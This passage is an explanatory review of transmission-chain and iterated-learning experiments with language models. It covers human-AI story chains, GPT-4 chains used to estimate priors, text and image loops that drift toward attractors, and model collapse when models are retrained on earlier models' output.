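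The 2025 experiment differed from the 2022 one in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference made the discovery persist. In 2022, people inherited a route through one network, while in 2025 they could learn a rule that worked on every network. The rule also gave a larger advantage, and learners could choose whom to copy. Simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that this choice matters, because programs made a lasting difference only if learners picked the best performer. Suppose one person in a generation of eight has mastered the strategy. On average, five of the next eight people will have that person among their candidates and can pick them because of their high score. If all eight chose at random, an average of only one would learn from that person.

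Four generations of people are also too few to show that the strategy would survive indefinitely. The advantage over the all-human populations fell from 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last. In pilot experiments, people discovered simpler strategies without help and failed to pass on ones that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Lasting benefits may therefore be limited to discoveries of moderate difficulty.

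### One person among language models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied chains of people and GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model by then. Each chain consisted of planning a story, writing it, and then reviewing and revising it twice. People did every step in some chains, and the model did every step in others. In four more versions, people did only one kind of step (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and the model did the rest. These are transmission chains but not strictly iterated learning, because a reviewer doesn't learn to do what the planner did.

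The researchers measured diversity by comparing each story with others written from the same prompt, with 0 meaning that they were all alike. Stories by people alone averaged 0.53 and stories by the model alone 0.19. When people did only one type of step, the final stories scored 0.40 if they revised, 0.36 if they planned, 0.28 if they wrote the first draft and 0.21 if they reviewed. The model's later revisions reduced diversity by 0.04 in stories with human plans and by 0.08 in stories with human first drafts. Stories with human plans may lose less diversity because the model tends to keep a story's events and change its wording.

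Li and colleagues recommend having people do the planning, because this made the stories more diverse and they remained as creative as the model's own. The evidence about creativity is weaker, because it rests on finding no significant difference with only about 24 chains in each mixed version. Raters gave the model's stories 5.1 out of 7 and the all-human stories 4.4. None of the four mixed versions differed significantly from the model alone, even the one in which people revised the stories, which had the lowest average of the four at 4.5. Revisers also had an advantage in diversity, because they acted twice and the model could not change their final version.

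### A model that answers its own questions

If one language model fills every position, the chain resembles a within-person chain. Zhu and Griffiths ran such chains with GPT-4 on several tasks already used with people. They did not retrain the model, so its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stayed the same. In one task, GPT-4 predicted life spans, and the computer chose each new age the same way as in the human chains. Each task had 100 chains of 12 steps.

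GPT-4's most common predictions for life spans, films, poems and cakes matched those from the human chains. It predicted the reigns of pharaohs more accurately than people, who overestimate them. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye from published graphs, so they can't say exactly how close the match is.

GPT-4's expectations about causes also looked similar to people's, but they were little help in predicting its other judgements. For proteins that switch genes on, a Bayesian model that used the measured expectations as its prior was off by 19 points out of 100, compared with 21 for a flat prior. For proteins that switch genes off, the flat prior did slightly better (26 points against 27).

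The results for proportions are harder to interpret. GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin tosses and estimated how often the coin would land heads, and a computer used this estimate to generate the next ten tosses. Most chains ended near 0 or 100 per cent heads. Zhu and Griffiths compare this with the human chains in which one of two words for an object took over. But when people predicted coin tosses, nine chains in ten moved the opposite way, towards an even split.

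A model that repeated the proportion it had just seen would also end near 0 or 100 per cent. After seven heads in ten, its estimate would be 70 per cent, and the next ten tosses might contain five heads or nine. Once all ten tosses came up the same way, its estimate could never change. More than half of such chains would be stuck after 12 steps, even if the model had no bias towards expecting unfair coins. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) uses this task again to examine how researchers can tell whether a model's answers are random draws or follow a fixed rule.

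Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to questions that models often decline to answer directly. For example, they told GPT-4 when human-level AI had arrived and asked when superhuman AI would follow. The median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. Unlike life spans, these answers had no known distribution to check them against, and a chain can settle on a year that is a poor forecast.

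### Retold texts and redrawn pictures

Other researchers have used chains to find out how models change a text, without trying to measure a prior. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave 20 texts to chains of six different models. Each chain had 50 steps, and at every step the model had to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. The researchers then fitted a straight line,

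final value = I + s × initial value,

to properties such as length or rudeness. If another 50 steps would change the text in the same way, it should eventually settle at I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. The strength of the attractor is 1 − s. With an I of 0.4 and an s of 0.2, for instance, a text would settle at 0.5, and each run of 50 steps would remove 80 per cent of its remaining distance from that value.

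Attractors were strongest when the model continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one. Rude language disappeared especially fast. Results from a single step could be misleading. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first produced less rude texts than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less rude. The fitted line gives only one attractor, so it can't describe every case. Texts from the two Llama models ended up in two groups, one more positive than the other, and a single attractor would lie between the groups or favour one.

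In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 steps with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They began with a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and tracked 26 pieces of information. On average, fewer than nine survived, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt usually vanished within a few steps. By the end, the article was about 50 words long.

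When people retell a story, they lose details partly because they forget them. Gemini had the whole text available, so the loss here came from selecting which details to include. The researchers had told it to share "the important parts", which invites a shorter version at each step. They did not run human chains with the same instruction, so it's unclear how much of the loss is specific to language models. Losing facts from an article is also different from failing to teach a skill. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) aims to measure how well models pass on knowledge of a task with known rules, which it says earlier experiments with chains of models had not done.

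In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain. The versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 for certainty on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, each averaged close to 4.4, so a reader at the end of the chain can no longer tell a guess from an established fact. People who read texts from the ends of such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

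Chains of pictures can change even more. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture in at most 50 words. The first model then drew the next picture from that description. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended 100 rounds later with a luxurious red room. The researchers ran 700 loops from 100 varied descriptions and sorted the results into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

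The count of 12 groups depends partly on the sorting method, which found between 14 and 20 when the researchers analysed smaller sets of runs separately. It is much clearer that the pictures lost their original subject, which also happened with other combinations of models. The size of each change depended far more on which model wrote the descriptions than on which one drew the pictures. The 50-word limit on descriptions was a narrow bottleneck, so the model drawing the next picture had to fill in most of the details.

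### Training on an earlier model's output

In all these chains of models, the weights stayed fixed. But developers also train new models on text from earlier ones. When this is repeated, rare words and constructions can disappear and the output can become more uniform, which researchers call model collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether this process resembles what happens to language in human chains.

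The researchers used two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, for ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to train the next. They started each round of training from the same original model, so every learner began with the same biases and inherited only its predecessor's text.

The researchers measured structure by checking whether sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms, much as experimenters do with artificial languages. They predicted that structure would first rise as the text became more regular, then fall as it lost useful distinctions, because learning alone had favoured a language with one word for everything in the human experiments. They also tried to imitate the effect of communication by having a larger model score how well each passage answered questions, stayed consistent and could be summarised, and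 passing only the best 70 per cent to the next generation. The table gives the correlations for Llama 2.

| Training text | At the start | Third generation | Tenth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, all passages kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificially regular text, all passages kept | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, best 70 per cent kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Keeping a random 70 per cent of the passages made no difference, so the benefit came from choosing good ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that model collapse follows the same trade-off between learning and communication as human language. The later fall in structure supports this conclusion better than the early rise does. They used the artificially regular text to rule out that structure rises only because the model removes irregularities, but structure rose by just 0.02 with that text. A rise followed by a fall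 isn't well established in people either. Beckner and colleagues saw this pattern in the four original language chains and attributed it to chance. A model that scores passages is also a poor substitute for a partner who has to understand them, since it may preserve structure just by rejecting badly written text.

The loss of irregular forms is a closer parallel. In a test with 200 English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62 to 87 per cent. By the third generation, rare irregular forms such as "wrung" had become regular ("wringed"), while the common form "went" mostly survived. The same thing happened in the simulations of Bayesian learners, which guessed the regular form for any verb they had not seen. Guo and colleagues report that the relation between a form's frequency and its survival closely matches a published curve for people. But they ran no human chains of their own,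 and their models learned from about a thousand times as much material as participants usually do.

### Does a language model have a prior?

A chain with a single unchanging model meets some conditions of the theorem better than any group of people could. Every learner has the same prior, and fatigue doesn't affect the answers. If each step is a new conversation, as in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the model also has no memory of its earlier answers.

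It is less clear that the model samples its answers from a posterior. Users can adjust how random a model's output is with a setting called temperature. If the model gives a word the probability p, it chooses that word with a probability proportional to

p^(1/T),

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, it samples in proportion to p, which is why Zhu and Griffiths used that value. As T approaches 0, it nearly always picks the most probable word, as a maximiser would. At 0.5, it samples in proportion to p². Learners who did this with their posterior in the earlier two-signal example settled above their prior. An experimenter could therefore get a different "prior" from the same model by changing a setting that has nothing to do with what the model learned.

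In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues assume that models maximise, and argue that a long chain then ends at a hypothesis with a higher prior than its neighbours. This can't be true of all maximisers, because those in the earlier one-signal example never settled on the hypothesis they favoured. Ren and colleagues also argue that filtering out unsuitable answers can steer a chain away from a harmful bias, which is consistent with the benefit of keeping only the best passages.

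Researchers disagree about whether to describe models as having priors. Zhu and Griffiths cite evidence that models approximate Bayesian inference when they learn from examples in a prompt, but say this needs more study. Perez and colleagues do not assume this and describe only where texts end up. Guo and colleagues call the likeness between retrained models and human learners a structural correspondence, and leave open when training is equivalent to sampling from a posterior.

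Reusing an unchanged model also differs from adding a new person to the chain. Each new person brings habits learned from different speakers, while the model has the same weights at every step, so anything new has to come from the prompt. The prompt includes the instructions, so asking the model to rephrase a text or to continue it can change where the chain ends. Retraining from the same original model at each step is closer to adding a new learner with a fixed prior. If developers instead keep training the latest model, each new version starts with the previous model's weights and learns from its text, so the prior changes from one round to the next.

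Even if a model has something like a prior, that prior may reflect what people write or photograph more than what they expect to see. Hintze and colleagues suspect their loops ended at lighthouses and palaces because stock photographs and tourist pictures are common in the training data. They suggest training models on different collections of pictures and checking whether the loops end somewhere else. Experimenters could not vary a person's whole past experience in this way.
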